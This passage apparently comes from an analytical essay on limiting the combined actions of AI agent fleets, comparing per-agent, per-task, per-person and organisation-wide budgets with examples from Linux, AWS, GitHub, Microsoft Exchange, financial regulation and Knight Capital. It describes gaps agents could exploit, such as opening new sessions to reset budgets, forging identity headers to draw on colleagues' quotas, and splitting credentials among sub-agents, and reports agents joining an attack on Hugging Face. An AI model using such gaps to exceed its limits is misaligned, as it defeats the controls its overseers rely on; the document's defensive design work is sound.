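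The paper doesn't specify whether such siblings share a counter, and its wording supports either reading. It describes a session-level state that the infrastructure maintains and updates as agents act, which suggests one counter for all agents. But it also says that each child inherits consumption "as a floor" and receives a narrowed authorisation record with its own budget fields, which suggests that each child continues from its own copy.

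Suppose the root agent has a limit of 60 writes and has made 10 when it starts three children, each with the same limit. If all the agents share one counter, the children have 50 writes left between them. If each child gets its own copy of the counter, each starts at 10 and can make 50 more writes, for a total of 150. The theorem holds in both cases, so it can't settle the question.

The proof does require some communication after the handover. If the root makes 20 more writes while its children are working, a child whose count still starts from 10 would have more writes left than its parent, contrary to the theorem. The software therefore has to tell the children about the root's later writes. But the proof doesn't require it to report a child's writes to the root, and siblings could learn of each other's writes only through such reports or a shared counter.

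Muruaga tested the system on 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all came out as expected. In a separate set of attacks, the system stopped an attempt to make three transfers under a limit of two, so it counts actions as well as scoring risk. None of the scenarios the paper describes has several children competing for the same remaining budget. A test with three children and one remaining transfer would quickly show whether the limit holds in that case.

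The Agent Identity Protocol, which Prakash designed in March (*AIP*, 2026), is a clearer example. It lets an agent prove who authorised it and what it may do. Each agent carries a signed credential, and when it delegates, it adds a signed block that names the helper and narrows the permissions. In one example, the original credential has a budget of $5.00, a research agent may spend $0.50 and its sub-agent may spend $0.10. A helper can't raise its own limit. Prakash tried 100 times to widen a credential by adding tools, increasing the budget or extending the expiry time, and the software rejected every attempt.

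But Prakash says explicitly that the budget is a ceiling written on each credential, not a running balance. The protocol keeps no counter for siblings to share, and the service that receives a request checks the stated budget without adding up earlier spending. A research agent with $0.50 could give ten sub-agents valid credentials for $0.10 each, a total of $1.00. Even one sub-agent with a $0.10 budget could spend $0.30 by making ten calls at $0.03 each, and the credential wouldn't stop it. An agent may record its actual cost when it finishes, but the record is optional and, by default, self-reported. Prakash leaves the total to the software that runs the agents.

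*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) describes the protocol's budget in the same way. Zhu and Wang point out that two children can hold the same narrow permission when only one unit is left to spend, and that narrowing permissions offline can't decide which child owns that unit.

Because these credentials have no shared counter, a service can verify one without contacting a central server. In Prakash's test, this added only about 0.2 milliseconds to a tool call. If siblings drew on a common balance, they would all have to update a shared record, and the service would have to consult it. The alternative is to give each sibling an exclusive share beforehand, which brings back the conservation rule.

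IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a September draft that is not yet a standard, requires all programs that can use the same grant to rely on one authoritative record, and each update to that record to happen in a single, indivisible step. An operator who can't arrange this must restrict the grant to one program or promise only a budget per program. Under this rule, a vendor whose three helpers each count their own writes up to 50 could advertise a limit of 50 writes per helper, but not 60 per task.

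ardurai's *verifier contract v0.1* gets a similar result by fixing where the count lives. It keeps one state for each original mission, including the budget consumed so far, and a grant derived from that mission may not start a new one. A parent could then issue as many grants as it liked without resetting the count.

### The same choice in Linux

Operating systems had a version of this problem long before AI agents, because one program can start others. Linux has mechanisms that correspond to both views described so far.

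The older one limits individual processes, each of which is one running copy of a program. The Linux manual page for *getrlimit* says that a child process inherits its parent's limits, including a limit on processor time in seconds. The manual page for *fork*, the call that creates a child, says that the child's processor-time counters start at zero. A process with a 60-second limit can therefore start three children that may each use 60 seconds. This satisfies attenuation because no child gets a higher limit than its parent, but the total time allowed still grows with each child.

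Control groups, which Linux added later, count a set of processes together. A new process starts in its parent's group, so starting more children doesn't get round the group's limit. Groups can contain other groups, and the manual page for *cgroups* says that subgroups can't exceed a limit set above them. According to the kernel's documentation, the subgroups' limits can add up to more than the parent's. Three subgroups may each have a limit of 50 under a parent limit of 60, because the kernel counts their use at both levels. The last row of the table above shows this arrangement.

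The precedent supports counting the whole tree, but it doesn't provide a ready-made action budget. Control groups typically limit how much memory is in use, how many processes exist at once, or how much processor time a group gets per period. Memory becomes available again when a process ends, and processor time refills each period, so these limits are closer to concurrency caps and rate limits than to budgets. A deleted customer record doesn't come back when the agent that deleted it exits, so an action counter would have to keep its total after all the agents had finished.

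### A new session starts a new budget

The conservation proof starts from the root of a task tree and doesn't limit the number of trees. Docker describes its software's budget as a ceiling for each session, not a lifetime quota. Sending another message in the same session, such as "continue", doesn't reset the budget, but starting a new session does.

If a limit of *B* writes applies to each task and someone starts *M* tasks, the combined limit is *M* × *B*. The task limit was meant to stop the total from growing with the number of agents, but the total still grows with the number of tasks. The engineer might start one session for badly formatted addresses, another for duplicate invoices and a third because the first stopped halfway. With a limit of 20 writes each, the three sessions can make 60. If she schedules the address job to run every hour in a new session, it can make 480 writes a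 day, the same number that a rate limit of 20 an hour would allow.

This can happen without anyone trying to evade the limit. If a job stops at its twentieth write, only some of the addresses in the table have been corrected, and the obvious next step is to run it again. When Docker's software ends a run, the user can edit the configuration to raise the limit or open a new session with the limit unchanged. Opening a new session is probably quicker, and the written limit still looks as strict as before.

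An agent might also start a new session itself. Docker lets developers give agents a shell for running commands. If a command starts a new session, the agents in it presumably get a new budget, unless a session identifier lets the software link them to the old task.

ardurai's rule doesn't close this gap, because a new mission may have a new count, and two separate jobs are normally two missions. Muruaga tested a related weakness with an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another. The system would have blocked the combination within a single session, but it let the split version through, as Muruaga acknowledges. That attack concerned a forbidden combination of actions and not a total, but an action counter that starts again with each session would miss the earlier writes for the same reason.

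## Third view: one limit for the person or account the agents act for

If the limit of 20 writes attaches to the billing engineer, writes from the address job, the duplicate-invoice job and a second attempt at the address job all count towards the same 20, however many agents take part. Starting a new session doesn't give her agents 20 more.

Attaching the limit to the engineer makes sense because she answers for what the agents do. She started the jobs and can approve more writes. If the agents damage a customer table, her manager will ask her to explain it, and by then the agents will probably have exited.

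People are also much harder to add than agents, since an agent can start 30 helpers within minutes but can't hire 30 engineers. If each of *P* people may make *B* writes through agents, the total is at most *P* × *B*. A billing team of eight with 20 writes each can make at most 160, and that maximum changes only when somebody joins or leaves.

Unlike a limit on a task, a limit on a person has to be renewed, because the engineer will still have work to do after the agents have used the twenty writes. Most of the limits described below renew automatically after a minute, an hour, a day or a month, which makes them rate limits. To keep a true budget, the company would have to renew the allowance only when someone approves it.

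### Which identity the software counts

Software that receives a request has only a credential to indicate who is behind it, so it has to record the request under some name it can read from that credential.

The simplest way to identify the person or account is by API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service. But a key is a poor substitute for a person, since one person can often create several. If each key allowed 20 writes, a person with five keys could make 100.

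GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, avoids this by applying one limit across a person's credentials. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, each user normally has 5,000 requests an hour, shared by all her personal access tokens and all the apps she has authorised to act for her, so creating another token doesn't give her more requests. GitHub also limits how quickly people create content, generally to 80 requests a minute and 500 an hour, including what they do by hand on the website. This is one of the few public limits that count something close to a consequential action. It is still high by the engineer's standards. If opening a pull request counts as one request, the Claude Code command that opens up to 30 of them could run 16 times in an hour.

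Companies that sell access to language models mostly count usage by organisation. OpenAI's *Rate limits* sets limits at the organisation and project level, "not user level". Two engineers in one project therefore share its limit. OpenAI advises developers to set their own usage limits for individual users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who goes over.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic sets limits for the whole organisation and a customer can set lower ones for each workspace, a subdivision of its account. Each API key belongs to a workspace, so a second key in the same workspace doesn't bring a second allowance. For customers who buy Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS), however, the starting limits apply to each workspace, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, so a company with three workspaces would presumably start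 with three allowances.

AWS lets customers choose what a limit attaches to in AgentCore, a gateway through which a company's agents can reach tools, language models and other agents. Each caller presents either an AWS cloud login or a signed token, whose claims include details such as the user's identifier and role. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that an administrator picks one to ten properties from these credentials, and the gateway keeps a separate count for each combination of their values. Picking the user identifier gives each user a separate allowance, while picking the role makes everyone with the same role share one.

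AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* gives the example of a company that sets both a shared limit for a group and a limit for each user. Its "Basic" users share 100 requests a minute, and each may make at most 20. The gateway checks the two limits separately and refuses any request that would exceed either. A user who has made 20 requests in a minute has to wait even if the others have made none, and everyone has to wait once the group has made 100.

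A limit can become meaningless if it counts by the wrong property. AWS warns against using a request ID, which would create an unbounded number of counts. Each request would start its own count at zero, so no one would ever reach the limit. Roles can cause a milder version of this problem. In the example, users who are both "Advanced" and "Beta" form a separate group with its own count, so giving someone a second role moves them to a different allowance.

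AgentCore can limit requests to a single named tool, which is fairly close to counting the engineer's writes. But it only limits requests per second or per minute, not in total. It also applies rate limits before it checks permissions, so a request the gateway then refuses still counts toward the limit. AWS advises customers not to rely on these limits alone for security, partly because the gateway lets a request through if it can't match it to a count.

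Snowflake, a cloud database company, lets administrators set a monthly spending limit for a team. In Snowflake's *Cortex Agents shared resource budgets*, an administrator creates a budget, labels each team member with a tag, and links the tag to the budget. The finance team might get 500 credits (Snowflake's unit of charge) a month for an agent it shares with other departments. When the team has spent them, the software runs a procedure the administrator wrote, such as one that removes the team's access to the agent.

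However, Snowflake may take up to eight hours to act after a team exceeds its budget, or two hours with a faster option. An administrator can allow for the delay in a spending budget by setting an alert at 80%, but eight hours would be far too long for a limit on production writes. Administrators also have to tag people one at a time, and a newcomer's usage presumably doesn't count towards the team's budget until someone tags them.

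| Name under which the software counts | Who shares one allowance | What raises the total |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| API key | Every program that sends the key | Creating another key |
| User | All of one person's agents, tasks and sessions | Adding another user |
| Team or role | Everyone in the group | Creating another group |
| Project or workspace | Everyone who works in it | Opening another project or workspace |
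| Service account | Everyone whose agents log in with it | Creating another service account |

### Whose allowance an agent uses

An agent can log in on its user's behalf or as itself, and this determines whose limits apply to its calls. Suppose a user asks an agent on AgentCore to look something up, and the agent calls a search tool and a language model through the same gateway. If the agent exchanges the user's token for one that lets it act on her behalf, AWS applies her limits to those calls as if she had made them. If the agent obtains its own token instead, the calls carry the agent's identity and the user's limits don't apply, so AWS tells administrators to add a separate limit for the agent.

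GitHub makes the same distinction. An app that acts for a user uses up that user's allowance of 5,000 requests an hour. An app that logs in as an installation, meaning a copy that an organisation or user has set up, has its own allowance of at least 5,000. For organisations outside GitHub's enterprise plan, that allowance grows with the number of users and repositories, up to 12,500.

So an administrator could limit the billing engineer to 20 writes and still not limit her agents. If the agents log in under their own accounts, their writes go towards a separate count, or none if nobody has set one up. Separate accounts can make sense, since a job that runs at three in the morning has no signed-in user. But then someone has to decide which person's limit the job counts towards, because the login doesn't identify that person.

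### Many people behind one login

A shared service account makes this worse, because several people's agents appear as one caller. Suppose the eight members of the billing team all run agents that log in to the database as "billing-agents". The company wants each person to have 20 writes a day, but all the writes arrive under the same name, so the administrator has to set one limit for the whole account.

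If she chooses 20, the first person to start a job in the morning can use the whole allowance, and the other seven people's agents are then blocked before they have made any writes. If she chooses 160, enough for all eight people to have 20 each, one person's agents can make all 160. Any number in between has both problems. At 80, one person can still make four times as many writes as the company intended, and if four people use 20 each, a fifth has none left.

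The shared login also makes it hard to tell whose agent did what. For AgentCore, Trend Micro's *Enable authorization on AgentCore gateways* notes that the log records either the caller's cloud identity or the user named in the token. If all eight people's agents use one identity, every entry has the same name. An auditor who finds 12 wrong addresses at noon could compare the times of those changes with each person's session history, but this works badly when several agents were writing in the same minute. If one agent is still making bad changes, disabling the account stops the other seven people's agents too.

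The simplest remedy is to give each person a separate service account. This means more passwords and permissions to maintain, but the database can then count by person without new software.

Glean, which sells workplace search and AI agents, lets a customer's program act for different users through one shared credential, a "global token" that isn't tied to any one user. The program can add a header (a labelled line sent with the request) that names the user it is acting for. Under Glean's *Rate Limits*, the request then counts towards that user's quota, not that of the person who created the token. Under the same rule, the billing team's eight people could keep one login for all their agents, while the database counted each write against the person who had asked for it.

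The rule works only if the header is accurate. JFrog's *Propagating User Identity From AI Agents to Your Tools* gives two conditions for a similar header in AgentCore: the receiving system must read and trust it, and the route to that system must prevent anyone from forging it. Even then, the program that holds the global token chooses the name, so the company has to trust that program too. If an agent can write the header itself, it can count its writes against the limit of any colleague who has allowance left.

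Glean recommends a version of this, suggesting that applications with many requests use the header to spread them over different users' quotas. That is reasonable for a limit meant to keep servers responsive, but it would defeat an action budget. Glean allows each user to start 30 agent runs a minute. If the header works the same way for agent runs, a program that named 200 users in turn could start 6,000 a minute, still within Glean's limit of 8,000 requests a minute for a whole deployment.

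A signed token is better evidence of who the user is than a header. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes tokens that carry both the user's identity and the agent's. To get one, a program has to exchange a token that belongs to a signed-in user, so it can't just enter a colleague's name. It could still misuse the token of someone who had signed in, and a chain of several agents needs a fuller record. But spreading 6,000 runs over 200 people who had never asked for them would be much harder.

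### Employers' caps and the number of tools

In 2026, employers began to limit how much AI each employee could use, mainly to control costs. Uber said in April that it had spent its annual AI budget in four months, and Mint reports that the company now limits each employee to $1,500 of tokens per month for each coding tool.

If each tool has its own cap, the total an employee can spend grows with the number of tools, just as separate limits for agents let it grow with the number of agents. Under a cap like Uber's, at $1,500 per tool, two tools allow $3,000 a month and five allow $7,500. The higher figure is close to the average at the 1% of Ramp's clients with the highest AI spending per employee, which Ramp, a corporate credit card issuer, estimates at about $7,450 per person per month. Big companies typically use hundreds of software programs, according to an executive quoted by Mint, and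 each program may eventually offer agents.

The same thing would happen to the billing engineer if the database console, the spreadsheet program and the coding agent each allowed her 20 writes. Her agents could make 60 changes to the same table.

Apple's cap appears to cover all of an engineer's use together. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, citing Bloomberg, reports a hard limit of $200 a day for engineers and a possible reduction to $25 for other staff. If the cap covers every tool, adding tools doesn't raise the total. But it renews daily, so an Apple engineer could spend $4,200 over 21 working days, more than an Uber employee with two coding tools could.

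Some marketing agencies talk to people who reach the cap, which is closer to what the billing engineer wants. PMG allows its staff $50 a day, and those who reach the limit more than once can get a larger budget or advice on using other models. At Brainlabs, people who reach the top of a spending tier show their work to the head of the department, who moves them up a tier if it is good. Dept, another agency, caps teams instead of individuals.

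A company could apply a single cap across tools by sending all their traffic through one gateway. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* promotes AgentCore as a way to do this, with limits for each user across every tool, model and agent behind the gateway. The cap doesn't cover agents built into another vendor's program, because they never use the gateway. And if an administrator sets the limit by both user and tool, each user gets a separate allowance for every tool instead of one shared cap.

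None of these staff caps would do much to limit harmful production writes, because a harmful action can cost very little. Apple's $200 daily cap would allow 10,000 calls at two cents each, the cost per call in Forcepoint's simulated attack.

### When several accounts count as one

A limit on a person requires a rule for deciding which accounts are hers. Financial regulators have long dealt with this problem, since people have a motive to split their money or trades between accounts. Two American rules differ on this.

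The first concerns cash transactions of more than $10,000, which banks must report. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, several smaller transactions count as one if the bank "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they add up to more than $10,000, in or out, during one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so transactions at different branches are added together.

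The words "by or on behalf of" contain two tests. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, illustrates the first with a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later that day, $6,000 in his employer's. If the bank knows he made both deposits, it must report $11,000, even though the money belongs to two owners.

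The second test is whose business the transactions serve. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if one person owns them all. A bank can conclude otherwise if, for example, the companies share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. If it does, it counts a $6,000 deposit by an employee of one company together with a $5,000 deposit by an employee of the other.

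The law also covers deliberate splitting. The definition of "structuring" in QuickCEN's *31 CFR 1010.100(xx) General definitions Structure (structuring)* includes transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the reporting rules. A person can break this rule without reaching $10,000 at one bank in one day. An equivalent rule for agents would cover an engineer who divided a 60-write job into three sessions of 20 to evade the limit, but not one who happened to have three small jobs.

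The second American rule concerns derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or oil. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission limits how large a position one trader may hold in certain contracts. Its aggregation rule, 17 CFR 150.4, generally requires a person to add together the positions in all accounts whose trading she controls or in which she has an ownership interest of 10% or more. She must also add the positions of anyone she is acting with under an express or implied agreement. *Position Limits*, from CME Group, which runs several large derivatives exchanges, gives the same test of control or 10% ownership.

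A trader who wants an exemption often has to apply for it. Under CFTC's *Notice Filing for Exemptions from Position Aggregation*, the trader submits a description of the circumstances and a senior officer's certification that the conditions are met. For some exemptions, the conditions include a barrier between the two businesses. CFTC's *No-Action Relief Regarding Position Aggregation Requirements Under Regulation 150.4* (2017) mentions the requirement that neither business knows the other's trading decisions.

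Another part of the rule, which resembles the case of many agents running from one definition, requires a person to combine accounts that follow "substantially identical trading strategies". According to National Law Review, relief that CFTC staff extended in 2019 limits this requirement to people who hold several accounts to wilfully evade the position limits. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) reports that staff have extended their earlier relief until a future rulemaking takes effect.

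Neither rule is an action budget. The cash rule starts afresh each business day and requires a report instead of stopping the transaction. A position limit restricts what a trader holds, so selling contracts makes room for new ones. But the way these rules decide which accounts belong together can carry over to agents. Ownership has no obvious equivalent for an agent, but control does. If the engineer can instruct and stop the agents on two accounts, their writes should count together, whichever login they use. If she reaches her limit and asks a colleague to run the remaining 20 corrections, those writes are still on her behalf.

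The two rules have different defaults. The cash rule counts commonly owned companies separately unless the bank finds that they aren't independent, while the derivatives rule counts a trader's accounts together unless an exemption applies. The derivatives approach probably suits agents better, because a company issues its own agents' logins and can require a named person for each one, whereas a bank has to judge outsiders from what it learns in the ordinary course of business. The company can count that person's logins together by default and require her to explain why any of them should be separate.

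### Leaving room for the person's own work

People may object that a shared limit makes them compete with their own agents. GitHub describes such a case. Some apps owned by enterprise customers can make 15,000 requests an hour on a user's behalf, and these requests also count towards the user's own limit of 5,000. If such an app makes 10,000 requests, it has 5,000 left, but the user's personal access tokens have none. A script she runs herself then has to wait until the hour is over, perhaps because of an app she had forgotten was running.

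The usual answer is a sub-limit, which caps part of the use at less than the overall limit. In Anthropic's example, an organisation may send 40,000 tokens a minute to the models and restricts one workspace to 30,000. The other workspaces always have at least 10,000 between them, plus whatever the restricted one doesn't use. The billing engineer could do the same with 60 writes a day by allowing her background agents at most 40, so that she always has at least 20 for herself.

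The sub-limit has to cover all the background agents together. If she gives the address agents 40 and the invoice agents another 40, they can use all 60 between them and leave her none. She can guarantee herself *r* writes out of a total of *B* only if the sub-limits on everything else add up to no more than *B* − *r*. AWS's "Basic" group doesn't meet this condition, because five users who each make their permitted 20 requests use up the group's 100 and leave none for a sixth. Snowflake's finance team can similarly lose access with most of its 500 credits unspent if other departments use up a 1,000-credit limit on the agent itself.

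A guaranteed share has a drawback, as equal shares among agents did. On a day when the engineer makes no changes by hand, her agents still stop at 40 writes, leaving 20 unused. She can approve more, but asking her interrupts her for a job that was within the overall limit.

The engineer may not need to count her own writes. GitHub has reason to include what people do by hand, since a flood of comments is a nuisance whether a person or a program posts them. Her limit exists because agents can make mistakes she doesn't see, and she sees the changes she types herself. If each agent's credentials name both her and the agent, the database can count the agents' writes toward her limit and leave out her own.

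## Fourth view: a ceiling on everything an organisation's agents do

If 30 people at the billing engineer's company use agents, and each person has a limit of 20 production writes a day, their agents can make 600 changes to the customer table in a day without anyone exceeding the limit. If all the agents rely on the same wrong postcode rule, those changes may leave 600 bad rows. The customers in those rows have the same problem whether one person's agents made the changes or 30 people's did.

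A ceiling on the fleet counts all those writes together. The argument for it is that harm often depends on the total that reaches a mailbox, a market or a database, whichever agents sent it, so actions should be counted at a point they all have to pass. Agents can cause harm together even if nobody set them up as a group. In July 2026, for example, about 700 of some 1,200 separate OpenAI agents under test joined in one attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

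A fleet ceiling also stays the same when someone starts more agents, opens a new session or creates another service account. Keeping one exact count across many machines is difficult, but the company doesn't have to decide whose budget a write belongs to before counting it.

### Counting at the sender or at the receiver

A company's agents share the places where their actions leave the company, such as its mail server. Agents from different companies share only the things they act on, such as a customer's mailbox. A ceiling at either place limits the combined actions of many agents, but the two ceilings protect against different harms.

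With a ceiling of 1,000 emails a day on the engineer's company, one customer could still get 1,000 from it and 1,000 from each of nine other companies. A ceiling on each customer's mailbox would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop the company's agents from sending one wrong invoice to each of 50,000 customers, because each mailbox would receive only one.

Microsoft has both kinds of ceiling in Exchange Online, its email service for organisations. A mailbox can receive at most 3,600 messages an hour, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming changes to mailbox receiving limits* (2021). Exchange Online returns any further messages to their senders until the limit resets. If 1,200 agents each sent three messages to the same address within an hour, they would reach the limit, although none of them had sent an unusual number.

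Microsoft set the limit because a mailbox with extremely heavy traffic takes resources from other customers and delays their mail. A limit of 3,600 messages an hour suits that purpose, but it allows one message a second, far more than anyone can read. A limit meant to protect the mailbox's owner from agents would have to be much lower.

The receiving limit was also flawed, because one sender could use all of it and the mailbox would then reject everyone's mail. In September 2021, Microsoft (2021) added a limit for each sender, set at 33% of the hourly total. Pitt Digital's *Understanding Microsoft Exchange Online Limits* puts that at about 1,188 messages. A sender who exceeds it can't reach that mailbox for a while, but other people still can. Three senders at their limits leave room for 36 more messages, so using up the hourly total now takes at least four senders.

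In the engineer's case, the customer database is the receiver. A counter on the database would include writes by agents built into other vendors' programs, which a counter at the company's gateway would miss. The company would need a separate counter for each database, so five databases with a ceiling of 1,000 writes each would allow 5,000 in total. That is less worrying than a total that grows with the number of agents. An agent may be able to create a new database, but it would contain no customer records to damage.

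### Microsoft's ceiling on outside email

On the sending side, Microsoft used to rely mostly on a limit for each mailbox, which may send to 10,000 recipients in any 24 hours. In 2025 it began to enforce a limit on the whole tenant, meaning one organisation's account with all its mailboxes. The tenant limit counts only external recipients, those outside the organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) gives the formula for a tenant with *n* paid email licences:

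$$R(n) = 500 \times n^{0.7} + 9{,}500.$$

Because the exponent is below one, having ten times as many licences makes the first term only about five times as large. The limit therefore grows much more slowly than the organisation. The table's last column assumes one mailbox per licence.

| Email licences | External recipients per day for the tenant | Per licence | Sum of the mailbox limits |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
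| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 12,006 | 1,201 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 22,059 | 221 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 72,446 | 72 | 10,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 324,979 | 32 | 100,000,000 |

Microsoft says it sets such limits to prevent misuse and keep the service available for everyone, and that Exchange Online isn't meant for bulk email. In a tenant with 1,000 licences, the mailbox limits alone would allow 10 million recipients a day, so they did little to prevent bulk sending by an organisation.

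Microsoft's counting method is useful for action budgets too. One message to a mailing list with 1,000 external members counts as 1,000 recipients, because the software expands the list before counting. This prevents an agent from making a mass mailing look like a single action. A thousand messages to the same person also count as 1,000. Some mail doesn't count, including automatic replies and notifications from Microsoft programs such as Teams. If an agent could get one of those programs to notify outsiders, those messages would presumably escape the limit.

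Once a tenant exceeds its limit, Exchange Online blocks everyone in the tenant from sending more messages to external recipients. This is a rate limit rather than a budget, because the block ends when the total for the previous 24 hours falls below the limit. That can take minutes or most of a day.

Microsoft introduced the limit gradually, starting with trial and single-user tenants. It reached standard tenants with up to 500 licences in April 2025 and the largest ones in April 2026.

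### The lower limit that Microsoft dropped

Microsoft had also planned a stricter limit, announced in *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024), that would have let each mailbox send to only 2,000 external recipients a day within its overall limit of 10,000. According to Cyber Security News, the aims were to reduce spam and to stop business applications from sending bulk email through the service.

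Microsoft withdrew this plan indefinitely in January 2026 (*Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit*, 2026). Customers had complained about disruption to their work and a lack of other ways to send bulk email, according to Petri's *Exchange Online Cancels External Recipient Limit Following Customer Feedback*. The tenant limit and the older limit of 10,000 per mailbox remain.

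Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) argues that few mailboxes would have reached the planned limit of 2,000 external recipients a day, but that some of those few send messages that businesses depend on. For example, one reader comments there that their organisation sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies over five days, once a year. That is about 7,600 a day. If one mailbox sent them all, it would exceed the planned limit nearly fourfold but stay within its existing limit of 10,000 and the tenant limit of any established paying customer.

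For agents, this suggests that a low limit on each one will sometimes block legitimate work that is concentrated in one agent. A limit on the organisation's total allows that work, as long as other agents aren't sending heavily at the same time. But the episode doesn't show that individual limits are a mistake. Microsoft kept a higher individual limit, and customers might have accepted 2,000 if the alternative for bulk mail had been free and easy to set up.

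### Creating more organisations

The total can still grow if someone creates more organisations. Practical 365's *After March 31, 2025, Exchange Online Meters Outbound Email to External Recipients* describes the tenant limit as a way to stop people from setting up a tenant just to send spam. Yet the formula gives small tenants more per licence. One tenant with 1,000 licences may send to 72,446 external recipients a day, while ten tenants with 100 licences each may send to a combined 220,590.

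Microsoft's latest change makes new tenants less useful for this. *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), published in August and revised on 29 September, limits a tenant to 10% of its normal allowance for its first 30 days and 25% until day 60. The ten new tenants would therefore start with about 22,000 recipients a day between them. The allowance for trial tenants drops from 5,000 to 500. Microsoft expects to finish introducing these rules by the end of November.

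Microsoft is also changing the formula for schools and universities with free licences, but not the standard formula. The exponent for free licences will be 0.3 instead of 0.7, so 10,000 of them will add about 7,900 recipients to the daily limit, compared with about 315,000 for the same number of paid licences.

A company could treat its agents' service accounts the same way. If each new account started with a tenth of the usual write allowance, creating ten accounts would at first add only one full allowance.

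### A limit that didn't stop the orders

In securities trading, the law already requires this kind of ceiling. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers that have direct access to stock exchanges or provide it to customers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to have controls designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker or dealer". So there must be a limit for each customer and another for the whole firm, with finer ones where appropriate, for example by sector. These thresholds limit the money at risk, not the number of orders.

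Knight Capital, a large American broker, had a limit that should have applied on 1 August 2012, but its software could exceed it. The account below comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted in a settlement without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router worked a little like an agent that delegates. It split "parent" orders into "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. An old part of the program had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. In effect, each parent order had a task budget. Knight stopped using that part of the program in 2003 and moved the counting function in 2005, but it never retested the old code.

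In July 2012, a technician updated seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server triggered the old code, which no longer had a working count. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

While processing 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, an average of almost 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. It eventually lost over $460 million.

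The unwanted positions built up in an internal account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million position limit, counting bought and sold positions together. If all $6.65 billion went into the account, the total was more than 3,000 times the limit, and at the average pace the account would have passed the limit in under a second. But Knight hadn't linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, so the router kept sending orders.

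Knight relied on people to notice problems. Its main monitoring program displayed positions only after the trades had happened, sent no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but it held positions from several sources and they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. While they were looking, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers as well.

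The lesson for a fleet of agents is that the software that approves each action has to check the fleet's total first. An administrator watching a dashboard may react within minutes, but parallel agents can make thousands of writes in that time. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the firm as a whole.

A firm-wide limit wouldn't have corrected the software error, and it would have stopped the orders only after some losses. The SEC also said Knight lacked a simpler control, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check would have applied to each parent order and probably caught the problem sooner, so the case supports a task limit as much as a fleet limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

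### When one task uses up the ceiling

Suppose the engineer's company has a fleet ceiling of 1,000 writes a day and no other limit. A faulty address job starts at 9:00 and uses all 1,000 by 9:30. As with any shared budget, everyone else's agents then have to stop. The same can happen in Exchange Online, where eight mailboxes that each send to 10,000 external recipients are enough to block outside mail for everyone in a tenant with 1,000 licences. Someone who took control of one of the company's agents could also use up the ceiling on purpose to stop the others.

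The ceiling would also stop the faulty job late. It has to be high enough for the company's busiest legitimate day, so it leaves a lot of unused room on an ordinary day. If the agents usually make 300 good writes a day, a fault can add 700 bad ones before it reaches a ceiling of 1,000. On a Sunday, when there are few good writes, it might add nearly 1,000.

Once the ceiling has been reached, the total doesn't show which job was responsible. Microsoft's report on the tenant limit shows how much of the allowance an organisation has used, but administrators have to consult another report or trace the messages to find out who sent the most. The limit also had no alert for administrators when Microsoft introduced it, although the company planned to add one at 80%.

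These are good reasons for the company to combine a fleet ceiling with limits on agents, tasks and people, but weaker reasons to go without a ceiling.

### An action has to pass every limit

With layered limits, the software checks each action against every limit that applies to it. Let $L_j$ be the limit at level *j* and $u_j$ the number of writes already counted there. The number of further writes an agent can make at that moment is

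$$\min_j \,(L_j - u_j),$$

the smallest remainder at any level. If the result is at least one, the software allows a write and adds it to the count at every level. Otherwise it refuses the write.

Gloo uses this rule for its agent platform. It offers budgets for the whole organisation, for each gateway through which agents run, and for each agent, and work can start only if every applicable budget has money left. In one of its examples, the organisation has spent $850 of its $1,000 for the month, and an agent has spent $42 of its own $100. The agent has also spent $4.50 of its $5 daily budget, so it has 50 cents left for the day, even though the organisation has $150 left for the month.

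Gloo's limits are approximate, like Docker's, because Gloo adds a step's cost only after the step finishes. Its budgets also count money instead of actions, and none of its three levels is a task or a person. It does record each cost by project and by team, so an administrator can look up either total afterwards.

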